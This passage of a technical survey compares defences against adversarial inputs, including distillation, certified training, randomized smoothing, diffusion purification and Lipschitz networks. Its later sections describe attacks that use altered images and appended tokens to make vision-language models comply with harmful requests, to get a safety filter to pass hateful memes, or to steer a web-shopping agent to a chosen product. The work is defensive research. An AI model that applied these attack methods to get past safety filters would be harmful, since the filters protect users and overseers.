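| Fast-ARD | 5.2 | 37.1% |
| Clean-image distillation | 5.1 | 21.7% |

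ARD takes as long as adversarial training because generating attacks on the student takes up nearly all the training time in both. Fast-ARD repeats each batch several times and uses a single backward pass to update both the attack and the weights. It is as fast as distillation on clean images and produces a much more robust student, but its robust accuracy is 13 points lower than full ARD's. Adversarial training with the same shortcut reached only 23.1% robust accuracy.

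These times exclude training the teacher. A WideResNet-34-10 takes about 70 times as many operations per image as MobileNetV2, so training the teacher first would take most of the computation. The saving therefore applies only to someone who downloads a robust network or trains many students from one teacher.

Newer methods also use the teacher more heavily during the student's training. AdaAD and CGARD compute gradients through it at every step of the attack. With a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, each such step takes roughly 12 times as many operations as a step on a ResNet-18 student. CGARD should therefore need more than ten times the computation of ARD for its extra 2.5 points.

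### Distillation for certified training

None of the students described so far has a robustness guarantee. Melis and colleagues combine adversarial distillation with *certified training*, which trains a network so that a separate program, called a verifier, can prove its robustness. Unlike a smoothing certificate, this proof has no chance of error from sampling, and it covers ℓ∞ changes directly.

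The usual tool is *interval bound propagation* (IBP). It starts with the range of values an attacker could give each pixel, then computes a lower and upper bound on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. At the output, it compares the lower bound on the right class's score with the upper bound on every other class's score. The calculation is fast, but its bounds are loose because it treats neurons as if they could vary independently. For example, if two neurons are always equal and lie between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but IBP allows it to be anything from −1 to 1. Networks trained on IBP bounds alone are easy to verify but lose a lot of clean accuracy.

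Recent methods therefore mix the IBP loss with adversarial training. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the adversarial training part with distillation from a robust teacher of the same design:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_T(x)\,\|\,P_S(x+\delta)\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The teacher adds only one forward pass to each training step. MTL-IBP is the most informative comparison because it has the same structure but uses ordinary labels. In CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method, the student copies the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

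| Data and ℓ∞ limit | MTL-IBP, clean | MTL-IBP, certified | CC-DIST, clean | CC-DIST, certified | AD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.8% | 64.4% | 81.6% | 64.6% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.3% | 35.4% | 55.1% | 35.5% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 36.0% | 27.7% | 43.8% | 27.9% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

Replacing the labels with a teacher raises certified accuracy by less than a point in each case. The clearest benefit is a gain of four points in clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, where CC-DIST's clean accuracy is higher still. Melis and colleagues report beating CC-DIST by 5.4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 in a controlled test. But they ran CC-DIST with settings chosen for AD-CERT, and it certified only 59.8% of images, compared with 64.6% in its original paper. At 8/255, SortNet, a network designed to limit how fast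 its outputs can change, certifies 40.4% without a teacher.

The student's gain over its own teacher is much larger. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures for the adversarially trained teachers within 1,000 seconds, though at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the teacher had 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The AD-CERT student has 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a point. However, its clean accuracy is 20 points lower than the teacher's.

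For this ℓ∞ limit, certified training also does better than the smoothed classifiers that Jeong and Shin trained at σ = 0.5. The best of those had about the same clean accuracy as AD-CERT and certified 29.1% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, a smaller radius than the 1.74 needed for 8/255. However, Melis and colleagues used a seven-layer network, and their largest dataset was TinyImageNet, with a limit of 1/255, whereas smoothing can certify networks of any size on full-size ImageNet images.

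## Smoothing and purification outside image classification

The methods described so far take one image and return one label. Smoothing needs a fixed set of labels to count votes for, and noise that suits the input. Purification needs a generative model of the same kind of input and must preserve the details that the task depends on. Chatbots, safety filters that process an image together with its caption, and detectors of fake speech each violate at least one of these conditions.

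### Voting on free text

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and writes an answer. Two noisy copies of the picture rarely produce exactly the same wording, so if each wording counted as a separate label, no label would get a majority. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add a second model, called an oracle, that sorts the answers into classes. They describe three versions:

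- For content moderation, the oracle labels each answer harmful or harmless.
- For a robot, it matches each answer to one of a fixed list of commands, such as opening the gripper.
- For open questions, it compares each new answer with those already collected. If an earlier answer has the same meaning, that answer gets another vote. Otherwise the new answer starts its own count.

The noise goes only into the image, so the certificate doesn't cover changes to the prompt. In the first two versions, the model and the oracle together form an ordinary classifier, and the usual theorem applies. The theorem fits the third version less well because it assumes fixed classes, while the groups in that version depend on which answers come first.

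The oracle is usually a language model too, and it makes mistakes. These mistakes cannot make the oracle's majority label unstable, since the theorem holds for any base classifier, however inaccurate. But they can make the label wrong. Suppose that a share $p$ of the answers really belongs to the winning class and the oracle mislabels a share ε of each class. The winning class then gets a share $q$ of the votes, where

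$$q=p(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p)\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the oracle's error rate ε is 5% and 90% of the votes are for "harmless", 94.4% of the answers are actually harmless. Random errors move the vote towards an even split, so the true majority is larger than the counted one. Seferis and colleagues conclude that someone who knows only that ε is below one half can safely use the counted share. Using the formula to enlarge the radius is riskier, because an overestimate of ε leads to an overestimate of robustness.

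Both results assume that the oracle errs equally often in each direction, but a lenient moderator mislabels harmful answers more often than harmless ones. If it passes 40% of harmful answers as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake, 60% of the votes can be for "harmless" when only a third of the answers are. Its overall error rate is then 27%, well below one half.

### Why a hundred copies may be enough

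Certification normally uses 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies, which is a lot when each one requires a written answer. But sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so the later copies add little. If most inputs have a top share above 70%, Seferis and colleagues estimate that $n$ copies give a fraction

$$1-\frac{1.64\,z}{\sqrt n}$$

of the average radius that unlimited copies would give. At a failure probability of 0.001, $z$ is 3.29, and the formula gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The failure probability stays the same, so using fewer copies makes the certified radius smaller but no less reliable.

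They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with σ = 0.5 and the language model Gemma 2 as the oracle. The prompts were harmful requests, such as asking how to rob a bank, from earlier work in which an altered picture made a model comply. Using 100 copies instead of 10,000 roughly halved the average radius and lowered certified accuracy by about 15%. On four A100 graphics cards, 100 answers took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. Up to about 50 answers took no longer than one because they ran in parallel.

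Seferis and colleagues describe this as a provable defence against such attacks, but they report only certified radii and did not attack the smoothed system. The radii are also small. At these settings, even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 1.60, which on a 224 × 224 picture covers a change of about one brightness level to every pixel value. Almost half of the answers can also be harmful when the majority vote is "harmless", which matters if the user sees one answer instead of the result of the vote.

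### Certifying image and text changes together

An attacker who can alter a picture can often add text as well. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits both the ℓ2 length of the change to the picture and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attacker may append to the prompt. Smoothing then adds Gaussian noise to the picture and gives each appended token a probability β of being replaced by a random one.

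Separate certificates for the picture and the text don't guarantee robustness when both are attacked at once. Suppose 90% of the votes are for "unsafe" and either attack alone could lower this to 55% at worst. Both certificates hold, but after the text attack has removed 35 points, the image attack needs to remove only five more to reach 50%. Applying the two bounds one after the other is valid but too conservative. Delattre and colleagues calculate the exact worst case for a given vote share, using the same Neyman-Pearson argument as for pictures alone.

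For a noisy text $z_1$, let $\gamma(z_1)$ be its probability after the text attack divided by its probability before. If $z_2$ is the noisy picture, $x_2$ the original one and δ a change of length $r$, the log of the joint density ratio is a sum:

$$\log\gamma(z_1)+\frac{\delta^{T}(z_2-x_2)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The worst classifier returns "unsafe" only where this sum is below some threshold $\log t$. For each text, that region is a half-space of pictures, and it is smaller for texts that are more typical of the attack. This dependence is what separate certificates miss. The value of $t$ is the one that makes the total probability of these regions equal the observed share of unsafe votes. After the attack, the unsafe share is then at least

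$$\sum_{z_1}\mathbb{P}(z_1\mid\text{attacked text})\;\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\sigma}{r}\big(\log t-\log\gamma(z_1)\big)-\frac{r}{2\sigma}\Big),$$

and the certificate uses the lowest value over all the texts that the budget allows. With text alone, many outcomes have the same ratio, so there may be no threshold that matches the observed share exactly. The Gaussian noise removes these ties.

The method also works on tables that mix numbers and categories. On census records, it certified over 30% of a linear classifier's predictions at radius 1.9 when the attacker could not change any categories. When the attacker could change two, it certified no predictions beyond radius 0.75.

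### The safety-filter experiment

The main experiment used LLaVA-Guard, a model that checks whether a picture and its text together violate a written safety policy. Delattre and colleagues built 400 test pairs from a public collection of hateful memes, keeping only pairs in which the picture and the text each pass as safe but the combination does not. The attacker wants the model to classify the pair as safe.

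A majority vote can't provide a text guarantee here. With β = 0.25, an appended token survives the noise 75% of the time. That token almost never appears in noisy copies of the original text, so the votes on the original are consistent with a classifier that returns "safe" for every text containing it. The guaranteed unsafe share is therefore at most about 25% after one added token and about 0.1% after five. To certify anything, the filter has to return "unsafe" whenever the unsafe share exceeds a tiny threshold, set at 0.0046%, or about one noisy copy in 22,000.

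| Method | Average image radius | Average number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image smoothing only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text smoothing only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid smoothing | 3.76 (with one added token) | 3.07 |

The averages cover only the 100 pairs for which at least one method certified something. The joint guarantee is only slightly weaker than the separate ones, but the low threshold inflates all the image radii. With σ = 1.0, a pair that gets exactly half its votes for "unsafe" has a radius of 3.91 under this rule and zero under a majority vote. These radii therefore can't be compared with those for image classifiers.

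At an image radius of 0.5 with three added tokens, the filter certified 38% of pairs at σ = 0.5 and 36% at σ = 1.0. With five or more added tokens, it certified almost none. If the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average certified budget was 0.33 tokens, so at least two thirds of the pairs had no guarantee against a single changed token.

Delattre and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on 20 pairs, alternating gradient steps on the added text and the picture to raise the share of "safe" votes. This share reached about 74% at the certified budget and 90% with four extra tokens. The attack did not break the guarantee, which fails only above 99.995%, but a majority vote at 74% would have accepted the pair as safe. The attack estimated these shares from 1,000 noisy copies, which is too few to detect a violation.

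### What a certified filter does not promise

The certificate describes an ideal vote, and the low threshold means that approximating this vote takes many noisy copies. If an attack leaves the unsafe share just above 0.0046%, a filter needs about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of getting at least one unsafe verdict. At the speed that Delattre and colleagues report for image smoothing on an H100 graphics card, this would take 26 minutes per input. With 10,000 copies, the filter would miss such an attack 63% of the time.

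The guarantee also applies only to inputs that the filter already flags, so a harmful pair that the filter misses gets no protection. The low threshold can cause false alarms, since one mistaken verdict in 22,000 is enough to classify a harmless pair as unsafe.

Attackers can also exceed the budgets by rewriting the prompt or appending a whole sentence. Even within the budgets, the experiment covers an unusual kind of failure, in which inputs are harmful only in combination. Such cases made up just 7.5% of the 1,680 samples in a broader safety benchmark.

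### What denoising costs other vision tasks

Smoothing LLaVA-Guard also involves denoising each noisy picture, and the damage this does depends on the task. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) put a one-step diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. They tested classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel), depth estimation, and retrieval of photographs of the same building. The table shows results for the smallest version of the network.

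| Input | Classification accuracy | Segmentation overlap | Depth error | Retrieval precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 94.9% | 79.3% | 0.55 | 84.5% |
| Light noise, then denoising | 95.5% | 79.0% | 0.58 | 83.8% |
| Heavy noise, then denoising | 80.6% | 61.3% | 0.79 | 62.0% |
| PGD attack, no denoiser | 0.0% | 10.5% | 6.41 | 0.5% |

Light noise does almost no harm. Heavy noise causes relative drops of 15% in classification accuracy, 23% in segmentation performance and 27% in retrieval performance. It also raises depth error by 44%, and by 57% for the largest version of the network. If the diffusion model uses the usual schedule, light noise corresponds to σ of about 0.02 and heavy noise to about 1.0, the level that large certificates need. These results come from single denoised copies, so averaging many copies might recover some of the loss.

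The attacks ran for 50 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 3/255. With light denoising, classification accuracy was 46.3% under PGD computed without the denoiser, but only 2.2% under SIA, an attack that applies random transformations to the image as it searches. Including the denoiser in the attack weakened this defence further.

Heavy denoising withstood every attack, but the adaptive attack was too weak to provide much evidence of robustness because it used one random draw of noise per step instead of averaging over several. When the attack included the heavy denoiser at every step, the resulting pictures didn't fool even the undefended network. Belousov and colleagues think the noise destroyed the perturbation, but the search may instead have failed because its gradients were too noisy.

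### Screenshots for software agents

Loss of detail is a bigger problem for software agents that act on web pages, because they often need to read small text. Diffusion models usually work on 256 × 256 pictures, and shrinking a page to that size can make its text unreadable. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* with an agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. They used Divide-and-Conquer, a diffusion purifier that adds more noise to the parts of a picture that the model attends to most.

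On questions about text in photographs, shrinking the picture before purification lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points, while purifying overlapping tiles at the original resolution lowered it by 4.0. The comparison somewhat favours the tiled version, which took a vote over 20 purified copies, while the shrunken version used eight. When the tiled version averaged over only four copies, it lost 10.8 points.

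To test robustness, Lin and colleagues asked the agent to choose one of five products on a 960 × 540 shop page. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel value. The change was visible, but people could still recognise the products. Without a defence, the agent chose correctly 93% of the time when there was no attack, and chose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages when there was one. In the table, the unaware attacker knows the agent's model but not the defence, and the adaptive attacker optimises the attack through the defence on the page being tested.

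| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more background noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion at one fixed noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, no denoising | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |

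Diffusion clearly beats the simple defences, even against the adaptive attack, which used exact gradients through the purifiers. But the adaptive results are only upper bounds on accuracy, as Lin and colleagues note, and the 57.5% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The attack ran for 60 steps. On 20 pages, extending it to 180 steps with a restart lowered accuracy by another 15 points for the fixed noise level and 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer. On ten pages, accuracy barely changed between perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 24/255 and fell sharply only at 128/255. This could be a sign of gradient masking, but ten pages are too few to tell.

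Adjusting the noise to the input did not help. Removing Divide-and-Conquer's attention mask made no clear difference. Sample-specific noise injection, which chooses a noise level for each input, kept 56.7% accuracy against the unaware attacker, while a fixed level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. The sample-specific method added too little noise because its estimator barely reacted to smooth changes in a photo, which resemble ordinary content. Purifying only the product photos didn't preserve clean accuracy, because the agent's choice depends on those photos.

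### Fake speech

Detectors of synthetic speech rely on faint traces that the synthesis leaves behind, and heavy purification can remove these traces along with the attack. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, therefore purify heavily only when a recording looks suspicious. They turn the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its loudness at each frequency over time, and use an image diffusion model that they fine-tuned on real and fake speech. The defence has three steps:

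1. Purify the recording lightly and measure how far the detector's "genuine" score falls.
2. If it falls by more than a threshold set on unattacked recordings, purify the original recording again with more noise and classify the result.
3. Otherwise, classify the original recording.

Kayhan and Yan used 600 fake and 600 genuine recordings from ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark. The attacker alters fake recordings to make them pass as genuine, changing each sample of the sound wave by at most 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives equal error rates for two detectors, AASIST and RawGAT-ST. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech, so lower is better. Quantization rounds the sound wave to fewer levels.

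| Defence | AASIST, clean | AASIST, unaware attack | AASIST, adaptive attack | RawGAT-ST, clean | RawGAT-ST, unaware attack | RawGAT-ST, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 61.9% | 64.2% | 1.3% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Quantization | 4.1% | 4.1% | 16.7% | 2.2% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| DiffPure | 4.1% | 9.2% | 26.7% | 3.2% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
| Selective purification | 1.8% | 4.3% | 25.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 13.3% |

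Selective purification preserves clean performance better than DiffPure, but it loses most of its advantage under attack when the attacker knows about it. Its first step flagged over 90% of the attacks made without knowledge of the defense but only about a third of the adaptive ones, because the adaptive attacker could keep the change in score just below the threshold. On AASIST, plain quantization did better than selective purification. On a third detector, selective purification reduced the error rate from 57.5% to 19.4% when the attacker didn't know about it, but Kayhan and Yan did not test the adaptive attack on that detector. An unattacked recording takes 8 to 15 seconds to process on one graphics card.

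The adaptive attack used only 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings and ran for only 20 steps, averaging eight random draws at each step. It also relied on BPDA. Evaluations using BPDA badly overestimated DiffPure's robustness on images, so a stronger attack would probably raise the error rates for speech too.

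## How to choose between the methods

The choice depends on whether the system needs a proof of robustness, which changes an attacker can make to the input, whether anyone can retrain the classifier, how long a prediction may take, and how many attempts the attacker gets. Answering these questions in that order makes sense because each answer rules out some of the methods.

### When measured robustness is enough

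If good performance against known attacks is enough, adversarial training is the method that alternatives have to outperform, and it has improved a lot since 2017. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The top model dates from 2024 and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report 95.76% and 74.97% for an adversarially trained vision transformer, but those are their own measurements, and RobustBench did not list the model.

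On CIFAR-10, the best robust models are now almost as accurate on clean images as the leaderboard's ordinary network, which scores 94.78%. On CIFAR-100, which is harder, the leader on RobustBench's list has only 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. Training also takes far more computation than it used to. Wu and colleagues trained their best model for 10,000 epochs. If an epoch means 50,000 pictures, that would take about 43 hours at their reported speed on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

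RobustBench cannot be used to compare adversarial training with smoothing or purification, because its rules exclude both. Its maintainers require models to make predictions without randomness or an optimization loop, because they consider that defences with these features often just make gradient attacks harder. They exempt defences with provable guarantees, such as that of Cohen and colleagues, from this criticism, but they focus on empirical defences and refer readers elsewhere for verified ones. The absence of purifiers from the list is therefore not evidence of how well they work. Distilled networks are eligible, since they are ordinary networks once trained.

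Separate tests of a WideResNet-28-10 allow a rough comparison of adversarial training and DiffPure. Adversarially trained with 20 million synthetic images, the network has 92.16% clean accuracy and 67.73% accuracy under AutoAttack. With DiffPure, it had 93.3% clean accuracy and 41.8% under attack in tests by Du and colleagues. The attacks differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 26 points. For ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5, where DiffPure had seemed to match adversarial training, it scored 77.7%, while Wu and colleagues report 86.06% for a larger adversarially trained network. The synthetic training images usually also come from a diffusion model. On this evidence, diffusion models improve robustness more by generating training data than by cleaning inputs.

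### When the system needs a proof

Smoothing provides a proof with a small chance of error, after thousands of passes through the network. Its main rival for ℓ2 changes is a network built so that its outputs cannot change quickly. If moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the list of logits by at most $r$, the network is *1-Lipschitz*. The gap between any two logits can then change by at most $\sqrt2\,r$, so the prediction is safe within

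$$R=\frac{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}}{\sqrt2},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two highest logits. A single pass gives both the label and its radius, and no sampling is involved.

It is hard to build an accurate network with a tight bound. The usual bound multiplies the largest stretch of each layer. If each of 32 layers can stretch some direction by 10%, the product is 21, even though there may be no input change that all 32 layers stretch this much. Orthogonal matrices avoid this overestimate because they only rotate or reflect, which preserves every length.

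Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a way to train with orthogonal matrices that takes little compute. An ordinary gradient step would destroy orthogonality, so they multiply each matrix by $\exp(A)$, which is always orthogonal when $A^T=-A$. Training steps in large networks are small, so a few terms of the series $I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\dots$ are accurate enough, and once per epoch they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. LipNeXt has no convolutions. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, it shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions. Hu and colleagues chose shifts because they are the only single-channel convolutions that preserve all lengths, at least for kernels much smaller than the image. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

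This design scaled to networks with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, the largest had 41.0% clean accuracy and certified 22.4% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. A separate model trained for a radius of 0.14 had 57.0% clean accuracy and certified 41.2%.

Smoothing still certifies far more images. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt with generated training data certified 55.8% at radius 0.42, with 92.7% clean accuracy. Smoothing with the best diffusion denoiser without extra data certified 63.8% at the larger radius of 0.5, with 85.9% clean accuracy.

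Computation is a better reason to prefer a Lipschitz network to smoothing than the risk of a false certificate, since a Lipschitz network certifies every prediction with almost no extra computation. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take many more noisy copies. The claim about copies is mostly wrong. In the earlier worked certificate, where 99% of 100,000 copies agreed and σ was 0.5, reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies lowers the radius only from 1.15 to 1.14. If the vote is unanimous, the radius falls from 1.91 to 1.82.

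### Which norm, and how large a change

*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) directly compares the main methods against ℓ2 changes on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 classifiers and about 500 pictures. The attack was PGD with 100 steps. Against smoothed classifiers, it averaged over 32 noisy copies and passed gradients through the denoiser. For these classifiers, "clean" in the table is the share of pictures that CERTIFY labels correctly at radius zero. The first figure is for the model used at radius 0.5, and the second is for the one used at 1.0.

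| Method | Clean | Radius 0.5, attacked | Radius 0.5, certified | Radius 1.0, attacked | Radius 1.0, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.4% | 5.2% | – | 1.0% | – |
| Adversarial training | 55.0% | 51.0% | – | 46.8% | – |
| Smoothing, noise training | 66.8%, 57.0% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 43.8% | 37.0% |
| Smoothing, ImageNet diffusion denoiser | 67.4%, 57.8% | 56.2% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 33.2% |
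| Smoothing, adapted text-to-image denoiser | 68.2%, 60.8% | 57.0% | 50.4% | 47.8% | 34.0% |

At radius 0.5, smoothing looks better. The adversarially trained network is correct on at most 51.0% of attacked pictures. Smoothing guarantees a correct answer on almost as many, and its accuracy on clean pictures is at least 11 points higher. At radius 1.0, the methods' accuracies under attack are too close to tell apart, since each figure has a standard error of about two points. Smoothing's guarantees at that radius cover only about a third of the pictures.

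But the adversarial training baseline is weak. It uses the 2017 method, with the same network tested at both radii. Its accuracy is only four points lower at the larger radius, which suggests that it was trained for larger changes and lost accuracy on small ones. Choi and colleagues also report clean accuracies of up to 72.6% for the smoothed classifiers, but they get these by using the unsmoothed classifier whenever the vote abstains. A deployed system shouldn't do this, because an attacker could force an abstention to reach the undefended classifier.

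For ℓ∞ changes of the usual size, adversarial training compares best. Smoothing certifies almost nothing on large images because its guarantees shrink when converted to ℓ∞. Certified training does provide ℓ∞ proofs, but it greatly reduces accuracy. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, a network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a clean accuracy of 44.73% ranks 92nd of 99 entries. AD-CERT has since improved both proven and clean accuracy. These figures are a poor guide to attacks that no norm describes well, such as stickers or rewritten prompts, so the defender has to test against the actual attack.

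### Whether anyone can retrain the classifier

Adversarial training, distillation and Lipschitz networks all require training a classifier. If the classifier cannot be retrained, only purification and denoised smoothing remain, and both need a generative model that suits the images.

Choi and colleagues wanted to do without the classifier's training data, so they used part of a text-to-image system as the denoiser. Such systems generate a small picture, then enlarge it with a second diffusion model, which receives a noisy large picture and, as a guide, a slightly noisy small one. Choi and colleagues used only this second model and gave it the noisy input in both places. They also set the guide's timestep 1.8 times too high so that the model would rely less on the guide's fine detail. Without this adjustment, certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 fell from 29.6% to 25.2%. The classifier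 was CLIP, which labels pictures by matching them to text descriptions and has only 58.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet.

They then generated one picture per class and used these to fine-tune the denoiser and CLIP. Certified accuracy rose to 31.8% after adapting the denoiser and 34.2% after adapting both. Someone whose classifier is fixed can't adapt CLIP. Even adapting the denoiser uses the classifier's gradients, and without them certified accuracy was 30.0%, about the same as with no adaptation. A customer who can only send queries should therefore expect the unadapted result.

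The method did well on everyday pictures. Across eight datasets, the fully adapted version averaged 53.7% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5 and 44.5% certified accuracy. CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet averaged 36.8% under attack. On specialised pictures, certified accuracy was only 11.0% for satellite photographs, 5.8% for skin lesions and 4.3% for crop diseases. These low figures are partly due to CLIP, which correctly labels only 21% to 43% of these pictures even without noise or an attack.

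### Time per prediction and repeated attempts

A system that has to answer within milliseconds needs a classifier that runs only once per input, such as an adversarially trained, distilled or Lipschitz network. If the system can take a few seconds, it can also use a smoothed vote or a purifier. Choi and colleagues needed about four minutes per picture for 10,000 denoised copies on four A100 graphics cards. At that rate, a vote over 100 copies should take about 2.4 seconds.

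DiffPure needs about as much computation as a smoothing vote over 100 noisy copies. In its ImageNet setting, it runs the diffusion model 150 times to purify one copy, while the vote with one-step denoising runs it 100 times. The vote also needs 100 passes through the classifier instead of one, but these usually take less computation than the diffusion passes. Smoothing therefore gives a majority decision with a provable basis for about the same computation that DiffPure uses on a single random draw.

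Repeated attempts by an attacker matter most for random defences, which can give different answers to the same image. An adversarially trained network always gives the same answer to a given image, although an attacker can still use many queries to search for one that fools it.

Smoothing handles repeated attempts better than purification does, if the defender plans for them. Inside the certified radius, PREDICT returns a wrong label with probability at most α on each attempt. Over a thousand attempts, the bound on the probability of at least one wrong label is 63% with α = 0.001, which is too high to be useful, but 0.1% with α = 10⁻⁶. The smaller α leads to more abstentions, because with 100 noisy copies and two competing labels, the winner needs 75 votes instead of 67.

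### The methods side by side

All accuracies in the table are for CIFAR-10. Each robust accuracy has a letter showing which test was used: (a) ℓ∞ 8/255 under AutoAttack, (b) ℓ∞ 8/255 under PGD with exact gradients through the purifier, (c) certified at ℓ2 0.5, (d) certified at ℓ2 0.42, (e) certified at ℓ∞ 8/255. Only figures with the same letter are directly comparable, and even those come from networks that differ in size and training data.

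| Method | Guarantee | Threats covered | Clean | Robust | Training cost | Prediction cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | Mainly the changes used in training | 93.7% | 73.7% (a) | Very high for the best models | One pass | Strong: years of independent attacks |
| Robust distillation (CGARD, ResNet-18) | None | As for adversarial training | 83.0% | 52.5% (a) | High, plus a robust teacher | One pass, small network | Fair: standard attacks, mostly run by the inventors |
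| Purification (DiffPure) | None | Small changes of any kind, in theory | 93.3% | 41.8% (b) | None for the classifier | About 100 diffusion passes per copy | Strong that early claims were too high |
| Smoothing, noise training (consistency) | Yes, with a small chance of error | ℓ2 | 75.8% | 58.1% (c) | About twice plain noise training | 100 passes for a label, 10,000 or more for a radius | Proof |
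| Smoothing, diffusion denoiser | Yes, with a small chance of error | ℓ2 | 85.9% | 63.8% (c) | Fine-tuning, or none | As above, plus a diffusion pass per copy | Proof |
| Lipschitz network (LipNeXt) | Yes, no sampling error | ℓ2 | 92.7% | 55.8% (d) | High, special architecture | One pass, radius included | Proof |
| Certified training (AD-CERT) | Yes, no sampling error | ℓ∞ | 53.7% | 35.8% (e) | Moderate, plus a robust teacher | One pass, plus a verifier for the proof | Proof |

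Defensive distillation is missing because there is no reason to choose it.

### Combined defences

RobustBench results show what often happens when researchers add a second defence to an adversarially trained network. One such defence, MeanSparse, removes small deviations of a network's internal features from their average. Another, SODEF, is the differential-equation defence that Lee and Kim also tested. The table compares each combination with the adversarially trained network alone, first under AutoAttack and then under the strongest known attack.

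| Added defence | Data | Network alone | Combined, AutoAttack | Combined, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| SODEF | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the apparent gain in robustness was actually a loss. BPDA was enough to defeat MeanSparse, and attacks computed partly on the original network defeated SODEF. Judging by the results for PixelDefend and DiffPure, most purifiers placed in front of robust classifiers would probably do no better.

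Mixing two classifiers has worked better. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of an accurate ordinary network with those of a robust one. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 83.08%, almost eight points above the leading model, and its robust accuracy is 41.80%, about one point below. The robust figure comes from the inventors' own adaptive test.

Combinations presented as certified need a different check, namely whether the proof covers the whole system. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine Lipschitz layers with random noise inside the network. They report certifying 41.1% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0. They argue that because each block at most doubles a distance, the whole network does too. But ten such blocks could together multiply a distance by 1,024. Their table also lists an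 older Lipschitz method at 37.6% for this radius, far more than the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues present as a record for Lipschitz networks. Until these problems are resolved, the reported radii are not a sound basis for choosing the method.

Smoothing and distillation should combine more safely. A small student trained on a larger network's outputs for noisy images would compute each vote faster. CERTIFY would count the student's own votes, so a bad student would only get smaller radii. This would save the most time for classifiers trained on noisy images. When a diffusion denoiser runs first, it takes much of the time, so shrinking the classifier helps less.

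### A small model on a device

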